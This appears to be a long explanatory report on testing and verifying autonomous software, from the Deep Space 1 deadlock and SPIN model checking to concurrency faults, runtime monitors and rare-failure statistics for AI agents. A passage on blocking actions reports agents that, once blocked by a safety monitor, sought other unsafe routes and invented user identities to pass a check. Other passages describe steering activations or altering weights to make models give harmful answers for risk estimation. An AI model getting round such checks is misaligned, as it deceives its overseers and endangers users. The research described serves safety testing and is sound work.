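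SPIN cannot read Lisp, so the team rewrote this part of the executive in SPIN's own language, reducing about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model. They left out most details that did not affect the lock table and limited the model to a few tasks and conditions.

SPIN starts from the model's initial state and works out every step that any thread could take next. It does the same from each new state, and it records the states it has visited so that it doesn't explore them again. When two threads could both take a step, SPIN tries both orders, whereas each ground test ran only the order that happened to occur. If SPIN reaches a violation, it prints the sequence of steps that led there.

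The team checked two properties:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition stops holding, every task that relies on it ends, either on its own or because the daemon stops it.

SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and took between half a second and 20 seconds. The work revealed five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and one only made the program do some work twice. The four serious errors all came from threads interleaving in ways the programmers had not expected. In one, the daemon could interrupt a task just before the task released a lock, and the task then ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the code except the release itself against such an interruption.

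Another error was in the daemon's own loop, which had the same unprotected gap between a check and a sleep that later stopped the executive in flight. If a condition broke during that gap, the daemon went to sleep without detecting it. Havelund and colleagues correctly suggested a critical section as the remedy at the time.

In 1997, the executive's developers agreed that testing would probably not have found these errors. The flight later supported their opinion for at least one of the errors, since a fault with the same pattern had gone undetected in every ground test.

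The checking took about one week, but the modeling took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks. Pecheur gives a lower figure for the modeling, 1.5 work-months, which may count calendar time. In both accounts, most of the effort went into understanding and simplifying the Lisp program.

The flight fault survived because it was in newer code, and nobody extended the check to it. Havelund and colleagues wanted to evaluate the tool, and they had neither the assignment nor the resources to model all of the executive. But once the pattern was known, a reviewer could have searched new code for other instances of it, which would have taken less work than modeling the whole executive.

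### A weekend search for the deadlock

After the failure in May 1999, Remote Agent's team gave the Ames group the executive's source code on a Friday and challenged it to find the error. The group set itself a deadline of Monday and split into two teams. The first team read the code and picked out about 700 suspect lines. On Saturday it gave these to the second team and explained how the code worked, but not where it suspected the fault.

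By Sunday morning the second group had built a small model in Java. A tool called Java PathFinder translated it into SPIN's language, and SPIN found the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

Simplifying the code took only about two hours this time, because the group had a narrow question. In the real program, the event counter could rise forever, creating an unlimited number of states. One simplification in the Java model was to make the counter run from 0 to 2 and then start again. Nobody had proved that this shortcut would preserve the error. A later tool automatically replaced the counters with facts about how they compared, such as whether they were equal.

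The weekend analysis is weaker evidence than the 1997 study because people had already narrowed the search before SPIN ran. The reviewers knew that the failure involved a "handshake" between two processes, and members of both groups recognized the pattern they had seen two years earlier. SPIN then produced a sequence of steps that confirmed their suspicion, which is useful but easier than finding an unknown fault when nobody knows where to look, as was the case in 1997.

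### Larger models and their omissions

Later work made modeling easier. In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues describe a program that translates a planner's rules into SPIN's language. They applied it to the rules for Earth Observing-1, about 7,300 lines, and checked whether two activities could use the satellite's data recorder at the same time. SPIN explored 2.5 billion states and found no violation. The search took 2.6 days on one processor or eight hours on eight, and it still did not cover every state.

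The translation also dropped times and durations and kept only the order of events. Checking the model could show that a camera turns off after it turns on, but not that it turns off within 19 minutes. Leaving the camera on longer than that was one of the satellite's real hazards.

In a small example from the same paper, the rules describe a rover that drills, stores its results and transmits them. SPIN found a plan that satisfied the rules even though the rover transmitted before it had drilled anything, because no rule required the data store to be full. The planner's own tests might never have revealed this flaw, since a planner stops once it finds one good plan.

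Aircraft software has needed similar compromises. Humphrey and Muñoz, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, modeled three components of ICAROUS, a NASA prototype for drones. They already knew that the part that activates the flight plan misbehaved. SPIN and its simulator showed why, one problem at a time:

1. The part waited for a flight phase that no code ever set.
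2. With that corrected, it sent the flight plan again and again.
3. With that corrected, the software skipped the part's final step when landing began.

After the last correction, all the properties held, but only for a flight plan of fixed length, with no other aircraft and no restricted areas. Pecheur warns that a property that holds for four components may fail for five. He concludes that model checking is better at proving a program wrong than at proving it right.

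### Two agents and one booking

AI agents can run into the same kind of fault when they share data. Suppose agents A and B each want to book the same hotel room for a different customer. Each agent checks the booking record and, if the room is free, writes its customer's name there. Their four steps can interleave in six ways:

| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| A checks, A writes, B checks, B gives up | One booking |
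| B checks, B writes, A checks, A gives up | One booking |
| A checks, B checks, A writes, B writes | Double booking |
| A checks, B checks, B writes, A writes | Double booking |
| B checks, A checks, A writes, B writes | Double booking |
| B checks, A checks, B writes, A writes | Double booking |

Four of the six orders double-book the room, although each agent acts correctly on what it has read. The fix is again to use a critical section, this time containing both the check and the write.

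With ten steps each, the agents can interleave in 184,756 ways, like any two threads of that length. The number of harmful orders depends on how many steps separate each agent's check from its write. If both check at step 9 and write at step 10, 97,240 orders, or about 53 percent, lead to a double booking. If both check at step 1 and write at step 10, every order leads to one except the two in which one agent finishes before the other starts. These shares are not probabilities, since agents that start an hour apart will rarely collide, but they show why a long gap between checking and writing is dangerous.

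A model checker does not have to go through all 184,756 orders, because many of them pass through the same states. When both agents check at step 1, there are only 142 states, each defined by how far each agent has got, what it saw and whose name is in the record. A checker would find the double booking almost at once, while a test that always starts agent A a minute before agent B might never find it.

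### Concurrency faults in agent systems

The gap between checking and acting is long for AI agents because a language model may reason for seconds or minutes between two actions. In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes shared data especially risky. In their example, one programming agent reads a file and writes code that uses a function from it, while another agent renames the function. Both agents finish their tasks, but the program no longer runs.

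A single agent can have this problem too. *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (2026), which covers agents that handle images as well as text, describes a race condition in which the environment changes after the agent has captured it, so the agent carries out an action that no longer fits.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case measured on a live computing cluster. Agent A had to repair every service that was running a faulty software version. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one of those services. A listed the services before the copy existed, and B read the service's version number before A had repaired that service. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was running the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the result would have been right.

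The same study tested ten pairs of tasks that the researchers had designed to collide. When the agents ran without coordination, only 13 percent of trials ended correctly. This is the success rate for tasks built to collide, so it doesn't measure how often agents collide in ordinary use.

Traditional remedies worked but removed most of the benefit of running agents in parallel. With locks, the agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial, because each read widely at the start and then waited for the other's locks. A detector broke each deadlock by undoing one agent's work and restarting it, so the two agents finished barely faster than if they had taken turns. Letting agents run freely and restarting them after a conflict used 83 percent more tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

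Lyu and colleagues instead notified an agent when something it had read changed, and let it repair its own work. This was 1.4 times as fast as having agents work one at a time, and the results were correct in about 95 percent of trials. In the rest, the agent received the notice but misjudged whether the change mattered. Correctness under this method therefore depends partly on the agent's judgment, which is harder to check than timing.

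Faults also occur in released software. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) tested a component of LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. When a language model requests several actions at once, this component starts them together. Khan gave three models a task with five steps, from creating a database to sending live traffic to it. GPT-4o-mini always requested several steps together, and in 22 of 30 runs they took effect in the wrong order. In some cases traffic would have gone to a database that did not yet exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time and never triggered the fault.

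The agent's transcript showed the correct order every time because LangGraph sorts the results before returning them. Anyone who read only the transcript would have missed the fault. Khan simulated the actions with artificial delays, so the result shows that the fault can occur in real software, but not how common it is. In another of his tests, four agents added notes to a shared memory block in Letta, a different agent framework, and 18 of the 24 notes were lost because later writes replaced earlier ones.

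Researchers disagree about what share of agent failures such faults cause. Yang and colleagues attribute a category called "inter-agent misalignment", 36.9 percent of failures in one study, to stale or inconsistent data. Khan reads the same line of research as a record of reasoning and coordination errors, with timing faults largely absent. Khan's reading seems safer, because the category covers more than agents working from outdated data. But the benchmarks behind such studies seldom make agents compete for shared data, so the studies don't establish that timing faults are rare.

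### Checking the harness before it runs

A checker can treat a language model as a component that may choose any permitted action at any time. It therefore does not need a full description of the language model's behavior, which nobody can write out as a 500-line SPIN model. If no sequence of choices leads to a payment without approval, for example, the harness prevents such payments whatever the language model does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey of 38 works, describes a system called AgentVerify that takes this approach to memory, tool use and the points where a person must approve an action.

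The approach works best for properties that forbid something. It is much less useful for showing that an agent will complete its task, because a component that may take any action may never do anything useful. It can also flag sequences of actions that a real language model would almost never produce.

Many properties of a harness do not involve the language model's judgment. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes 30 design decisions in harness software, including what happens when the network drops or a person presses Stop. It states them as invariants, conditions that must always hold, so that developers can test them. It does not claim that any harness satisfies them, and it marks some as false in its author's own harness.

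Some tools avoid the manual modeling that took 12 person-weeks in 1997. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts a diagram of an agent's workflow directly from code written for any of four common frameworks. It checks, for example, whether the agent can reach a destructive tool without passing a human review. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that among 18 workflows, 27 percent had structural defects and 55 percent broke a rule requiring human approval. Each check took less than a second for diagrams of up to 5,000 nodes. The researchers chose the workflows, so the percentages may not be typical.

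This kind of check needs a workflow that developers have fixed in advance, but many agents choose their steps as they go, or even write new tools. *L3M* (2026) addresses the new tools by checking each program an agent writes before loading it. The program can use only the capabilities the agent already had, so it does not widen the agent's permissions.

Coding agents can now do some of the modeling. *Specula* (2026) uses them to write formal models of existing system code and compare those models with records of real runs. For programs with several threads, it records when each operation began and ended, then searches for an order of steps that fits both the record and the model. Automating this work makes it much more practical to recheck code after each change, which nobody did for Remote Agent's executive.

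Even if a model matches real runs, it may not be detailed enough. If a model of Remote Agent's faulty loop treated the check and the sleep as one step, it would match all of the thousands of ground runs, because no signal arrived between the two in any of them. But the deadlock would be impossible in that model, so a checker would wrongly report that the program was sound.

The opposite mistake, a reported fault that the real program does not have, is easier to catch. *AgentRFC* (2026) checks 11 security properties of the protocols that agents use to communicate. When it finds a violation, it replays the same steps on a working implementation to test whether the fault is real.

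Model size still limits exhaustive checking. Khan's models had two agents, at most two shared data items and at most four operations. The largest complete check covered 9.3 million states. With three agents and six operations, the checker explored more than 150 million states in ten minutes without finishing. Small models can still reveal real faults, since the deadlock on Deep Space 1 needed only two threads and two events. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study that had applied model checking to realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

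### Blocking actions while the agent runs

A harness can also check each action just before it happens. This doesn't require modeling every possible future, and it works for agents that plan as they go. Remote Agent's developers did a simpler version of this after test runs had finished. According to Pecheur, a group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory loaded the messages from about 60 test runs into a database and searched them for violations of the flight rules. Each search took about two minutes, and none found a violation.

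*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an account. Agent-C translates the rules into logic and applies them while the language model is still writing its request, so the request has to comply. The survey reports that Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 77.4 to 100 percent. GPT-5 also completed slightly more tasks, 70.6 percent compared with 66.1 percent.

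*Soteria* (2026) combines checks before and during a run. Each tool has a contract that states what must be true before the agent uses it and what will be true afterward. For example, a payment must have a positive amount and a valid payment method. The system checks the whole plan against these contracts before the run, and during the run it blocks any action that breaks a rule. The agent can then use the checked plan to continue.

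An agent needs a way to continue after a block, because blocking alone can leave it unable to do its job. The survey describes tests on simulated customer service in which a monitor stopped up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they looked for other unsafe routes, and some invented user identities to get past a check. Agent-C's better results suggest that this is not inevitable, but the two studies used different rules and set-ups. The survey rates the evidence for seven of its nine main conclusions as very uncertain.

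*ProbGuard* (2025) tries to act earlier by estimating from past runs how likely the agent is to break a rule soon. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. Its estimates are probably weakest for the kind of rare sequences that caused trouble on spacecraft, because past runs contain few or no examples of them.

A monitor also needs access to everything relevant. *S-Bus* (2026) precisely defines a race between agents as two agents reading the same version of a record and both writing changes based on it, with neither rereading the record after the first write. A program can detect this from a log without understanding the text. But Lyu and colleagues note that in S-Bus's own test on programming tasks, the system could not observe 74 percent of reads.

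### Properties that nobody can write down

A checker cannot determine whether a property expresses what its author meant. In one test the survey cites, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. It got the syntax right 96.1 percent of the time but the meaning only 24.8 percent. Newer models probably do better, but a wrong property that goes unnoticed is still dangerous, because the checker will then report success for an unsafe program.

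Both Soteria and Agent-C can use a language model to draft their rules. This saves work, but as on Earth Observing-1, a plan and the rule meant to check it can then share the same mistake. People who know the task need to read the rules, which is easier because the rules are usually much shorter than the program.

Some requirements are hard to express as rules. A harness can require approval before an agent deletes a file, but it cannot prove that deleting the file is a good idea. *Agentproof* therefore does not check the content of a language model's answers.

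The repair on the computing cluster shows that some errors can be detected only if someone has specified the correct result. Before finishing, agent A listed the services again and saw the new trial copy, but decided that the copy was not part of its task. It broke no rule about permissions. Lyu and colleagues could count the result as wrong because they had written down the correct final state for each pair of tasks. A user who asks an agent to "clean up this project" has usually not written one down, and may not know what it should be until something is missing.

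## How much does a clean test record prove about rare failures?

Developers depend on test records whenever a program is too large, or its purpose too vague, to check exhaustively. A clean record shows that failures are probably rarer than a certain limit, but halving that limit takes twice as many clean runs. If people use a program millions of times a day, it could pass a few thousand test runs and still fail many times a day. The limit also holds only if the test runs resemble real use.

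### The 3/n rule

Suppose each run of a program fails with probability p, independently of the other runs. One run then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n runs in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean series becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p for which a clean series would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

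For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). That equals 0.05 when pn is about 3, so p is about 3/n. After n clean runs, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

For 3,000 clean runs, roughly the number Muscettola gave for Deep Space 1, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. An agent that runs a million times a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still be consistent with that record. To lower the limit to one failure a day, testers would need three million clean runs.

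The table shows how easily 3,000 runs can miss a fault.

| The fault strikes on average once in | Chance that 3,000 runs miss it | Failures per day in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 runs | Less than 0.01% | About 3,300 |
| 1,000 runs | 5% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 runs | 37% | About 330 |
| 30,000 runs | 90% | About 33 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 99.7% | 1 |

### Tests that do not resemble real use

The formula assumes that p is the same in the tests and in later use. For the deadlock on Deep Space 1, p depended on thread timing, which the testbeds did not reliably reproduce. The ground runs therefore put an upper limit on the deadlock rate on the testbeds but not in flight, and more runs of the same kind would not have changed this.

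Hours are also a better unit than runs for counting the tests, because a longer run gave the fault more opportunities to occur. The 300 hours of system-level testing are consistent with a rate of up to one deadlock per 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a deadlock in the first 20 hours of use in flight is 18 percent. Counting the about 1,830 ground runs that involved more than the planner instead gives a limit of 0.16 percent per run, which makes a deadlock on the first flight seem extremely unlikely.

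The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a program always fails in one in every 1,000 scenarios and never in the others. If testers run 3,000 different scenarios, they have a 5 percent chance of missing the fault. If they run 300 scenarios ten times each, they still do 3,000 runs, but the chance of missing it is 74 percent because repeating a scenario gives the same result.

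Language models tend to fail on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on many versions of school mathematics problems, with different names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of one model's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test set without that fraction would have made the model look several times more reliable than it was.

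Even a small change of wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective at drawing harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million. For the most harmful of its 25 rewordings, it was 28 percent. A million clean answers to the original request would have given a tester almost no evidence about how the model would respond to that rewording.

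### The arguments of 1993

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that some software needs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. That limit is about one failure in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see one. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

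Butler and Finelli also examine whether testers can save time by repairing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

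Frequent faults tend to show up first, so each repair leaves a program whose remaining faults are harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) describes a command and control system in which raising the estimated mean time to the next failure by a factor of 3.6 took almost 12 times as much testing. It also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

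Their main argument concerns software that has run without any failure. Suppose testers know nothing about its failure rate beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only even odds of running another 1,000 without one, and a 9 percent chance of running another 10,000. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first need to observe a billion.

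These figures are for systems such as flight controls, and AI agents are in some ways easier to test. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work when a system rarely receives inputs and testers can run it much faster than in real use. Developers can also run many copies of an agent at once. Three million runs of ten minutes each would take 57 years one after another, but only three weeks on 1,000 copies. A large developer could therefore test to a limit of one failure in a million runs. Testing to a limit of one in a billion would take 57 years on the same 1,000 copies.

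In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. They point out that with longer tests, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test setup works properly and whether the test oracle, the method for deciding if a result is correct, can be trusted. If an oracle misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n apparently clean runs doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it can't recognize a certain kind of failure at all, the runs give no limit for that kind.

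Some engineers instead concluded from the 1993 arguments that regulators were right to certify aircraft software on the basis of good development practice, since nobody can demonstrate such low failure rates. Others think it infeasible to measure design faults by probabilities, and believe that demanding such figures wastes resources and tempts people to delude themselves. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a choice between two sets of practices still depends on which one makes accidents less likely. Their reply is convincing, since leaving out the probability does not remove the uncertainty. They add that they never set a universal numerical limit on what testing can show, although others often cite them for one.

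### What evidence from outside the tests can add

Testers usually know something about a program before they run it, and they can use Bayesian statistics to combine this prior evidence with the test results. How much this helps depends on the fault.

Suppose a review has made engineers 90 percent confident that a program contains no deadlock. They think a deadlock, if there is one, would occur once in 1,000 runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the probability that the program contains a deadlock falls from 10 percent to about 0.55 percent, because a fault that frequent would probably have appeared. But if the deadlock would occur only once in 100,000 runs, the same clean record lowers the probability only to 9.7 percent, and almost all the engineers' confidence still comes from the review.

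Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion for failure rates. An engineer who has tested a program for only 1,000 hours can't claim a 50 percent chance that it will run for a million hours without failure unless the engineer essentially believed this before the tests. They doubt that a developer's record can justify such a strong belief. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes in five projects, that chance is 86 percent, and the next project may differ from the previous ones.

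In their later paper they put more weight on the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no faults at all. Reviews and proofs can be direct evidence that a program has no faults, but they are little help in estimating whether it fails once in a million runs or once in a billion. A successful model check is also evidence of perfection, provided the model matches the code.

Engineers seldom have precise beliefs about a failure rate, and two who look at the same review may choose different numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for partial beliefs, such as being 90 percent sure that the rate is below a certain value. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the method then considers every complete set of beliefs consistent with the partial ones and reports the lowest confidence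 that any of those sets supports.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that if the stated prior beliefs are too sparse, the guaranteed confidence is zero however many runs succeed. The paper defends this result as an accurate report of weak evidence. It also warns against restarting the count of runs after a repair. It is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. With one failure in n runs, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability is about 4.7/n.

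Clean runs can even lower confidence in a program's reliability, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). A long clean series is more likely if runs tend to succeed or fail together. If engineers can't rule out that a program of this kind fails slightly too often, a growing clean series makes that possibility more credible. This is a worst case, but a good reason to gather evidence about the program before a long series of tests.

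A project can also design the rest of the system so that it can tolerate less reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance for nuclear power plants, under which engineers could never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. The command that disabled Remote Agent served a similar purpose on Deep Space 1.

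### Making failures more frequent

In importance sampling, testers run an altered version of the system that fails more often. To correct for the extra failures, they count each failure as only a fraction of one. That fraction is the probability of the failing output in the original system divided by its probability in the altered one.

Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 runs, and an altered version gives it once in ten. Because the altered version gives the answer 1,000 times as often, each of its harmful answers counts as 1/1,000. In 500 runs it will give about 50 of them, which add up to 0.05, and dividing that by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000. If testers ran the original model 500 times instead, they would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful answer.

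Angell and colleagues make a model less likely to refuse by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations. On five open models and 313 harmful requests, their estimates of how often the unaltered models give harmful answers generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Unaltered, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when asked once, but to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 attempts.

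Some of the researchers' estimates are too low to check this way. They estimated the risk for one request at five in a trillion, but 10,000 clean answers can show only that a rate is below about three in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's internals. The researchers tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason at length first, so its accuracy for agents that take many steps is unknown.

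Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much rarer events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. Their method alters the model's weights step by step to make the event more likely, while limiting how far the altered model departs from the original. For events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain repetition in the settings that were easiest to verify. Once the weights had been altered, estimates from 128 samples came within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95 percent of attempts, on average. Such estimates are rough, but they can still distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from one in a billion. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion weights, and the events were particular words or word fragments appearing in the text.

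The main danger in importance sampling is missing a type of failure that rarely occurs in the altered system. Suppose the real system can fail in two ways, each once in a million runs, but almost all of the altered system's failures are of one type. The estimate will usually be half the true rate, and nothing in the samples will reveal the error.

Testers on Deep Space 1 could have made the computer pause thread A more often between its check and its sleep, which would probably have exposed the deadlock quickly. They couldn't have calculated a failure rate from this, because nobody had measured how often such pauses occurred in flight. But they would have found the fault, which was more important than knowing its rate.

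Other methods leave the system unchanged and choose its test runs more carefully:

- **Learning which inputs fail.** Kim and colleagues start with random inputs, observe which ones fail and then choose similar inputs more often, with the usual correction. To estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10 percent, plain repetition needs ten million runs. In the best case among the less extreme rates they tested, their method needed 156 times fewer runs than plain repetition. But it learns nothing from a batch without failures, and the researchers left out problems on which a model failed too rarely.
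- **Copying promising runs.** Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift effort toward unfinished outputs that seem to be heading for the failure. If one run in 100 reaches a risky halfway point, testers can continue each such run 100 times and count each result as 1/100. Liu and colleagues choose the runs by the model's internal signals and report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain repetition gives, for both small and large models.

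Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail. A learning program controls the random events in a simulation, such as sensor errors or the movements of other aircraft. It gets a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the events that led to it were likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how researchers used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They looked for near-collisions between two or three simulated aircraft and reported their results to the system's developers.

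*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports that the method found a predicted flight path with a curve that continued about three nautical miles past its intended end. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a newer learning method was faster than the earlier tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. Adaptive stress testing is good at finding faults to repair, but an unsuccessful search does not give a limit like 3/n, because the search may have missed a failure or the simulation may not include the events that cause it.

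### Forecasting from the worst cases

Developers can also use the worst results of a small test to forecast the worst results of a larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first estimate how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behavior, even if it has not yet done so. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

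Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the forecast is about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2 percent, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7 percent for the worst in 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

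In tests on queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the method used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities was too low 72 percent of the time.

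Jones and colleagues made these checks on simulated deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, and did not compare a forecast with failures in live use. Both the test and the simulated deployments also drew their queries from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users start asking for different things. The method can reveal a risk that grows with scale, but it would not have helped on Deep Space 1, where the conditions changed.

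Angell and colleagues later used better probability estimates for similar forecasts. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, made forecasts from 30 percent of them and checked the forecasts on the rest. The forecasts agreed well with the results, but the test was probably easier than it sounds because each request had 25 rewordings, so almost every request in the second group would also have had a version in the first.

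### What Waymo's record leaves open

Waymo's driverless taxis have far more real-world exposure than any autonomous spacecraft. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that over 271 million miles, the taxis were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) gives the company's percentage. Together, the figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Chance would typically shift a count of 185 by only about 14 crashes either way, so it can't explain the gap.

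An independent study covering about 50 million miles also found a large advantage for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Such an average can hide differences between places, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

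Injury statistics also leave out mistakes that hurt nobody. If several driverless cars entered a freeway construction closure without hitting anything, the incident would not appear in them. The cars would probably all have made the same mistake, because they run the same software, so their failures would not be independent.

Such an incident would not contradict Waymo's safety record. The 271 million miles are strong evidence about ordinary driving, but the strength of the evidence about freeway closures depends on how many different closures the cars have encountered. If they had handled 30 without trouble, by the 3/n rule they could still fail at up to one closure in ten.

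## Do AI agents fail on rare paths for the same reasons?

AI agents fail partly for the same reasons as autonomous spacecraft, mostly when the cause is in the software or test environment around the language model. But the model also sometimes takes an action that its instructions plainly forbid, which onboard planners have not done. The serious incidents so far have involved both kinds of failure. On Deep Space 1, the rare element was unlucky timing, which made ordinary code fail in an ordinary situation, whereas with AI agents it is more often the situation that is unusual, and the agent then does something that models commonly do there.

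### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent may succeed at a task once and fail at the same task an hour later. Researchers therefore report two measures besides the average success rate. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

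pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds in 95 percent of tries will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten, which is the probability pass@k measures when k is 10. The chance that it succeeds all ten times, which pass^k measures, is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep the one that works, but pass^k is better for an airline whose agent changes bookings, because each passenger gets only one try.

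In practice, testers run a task n times and count the successes, c. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual estimates, in which C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent succeeds in five of ten tries. Of the 120 ways to choose three of those tries, ten contain only successes and ten contain only failures, so pass@3 is about 92 percent and pass^3 is about 8 percent.

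*ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that real runs often deviate from the formula p^k. One reason is that tasks differ. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60 percent of tries. The first always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 40. The second has a 60 percent chance on each task. Over eight tries, pass^8 is 60 percent for the first agent and 1.7 percent for the second. The first is much easier to use because its owner can find out which tasks it cannot do and avoid assigning them to it.

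### What repeated runs have shown

The table gives some results from the second half of 2026.

| Test | Model | Success per try | Success on every try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 tries | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Financial auditing, 8 tries | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| | GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
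| | Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Elementary questions, 16 answers | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |

For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) wrote the 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and checked the databases after each try. A plausible reply to the customer did not count if the agent had changed the wrong record. Claude Opus 5 led Kimi K3 by only nine percentage points on a single try, but it completed 2.7 times as many tasks on all 20 tries.

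In the auditing results from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5's failures cluster on particular tasks. If it had the same 69 percent chance of passing every task, it would pass eight tries in a row only 5 percent of the time, but it did so 44 percent of the time. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test with 25 banking tasks, which model ranks first depends on the measure. In one setting, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once in eight tries but none every time, while Claude Opus solved 17 at least once and six of those every time.

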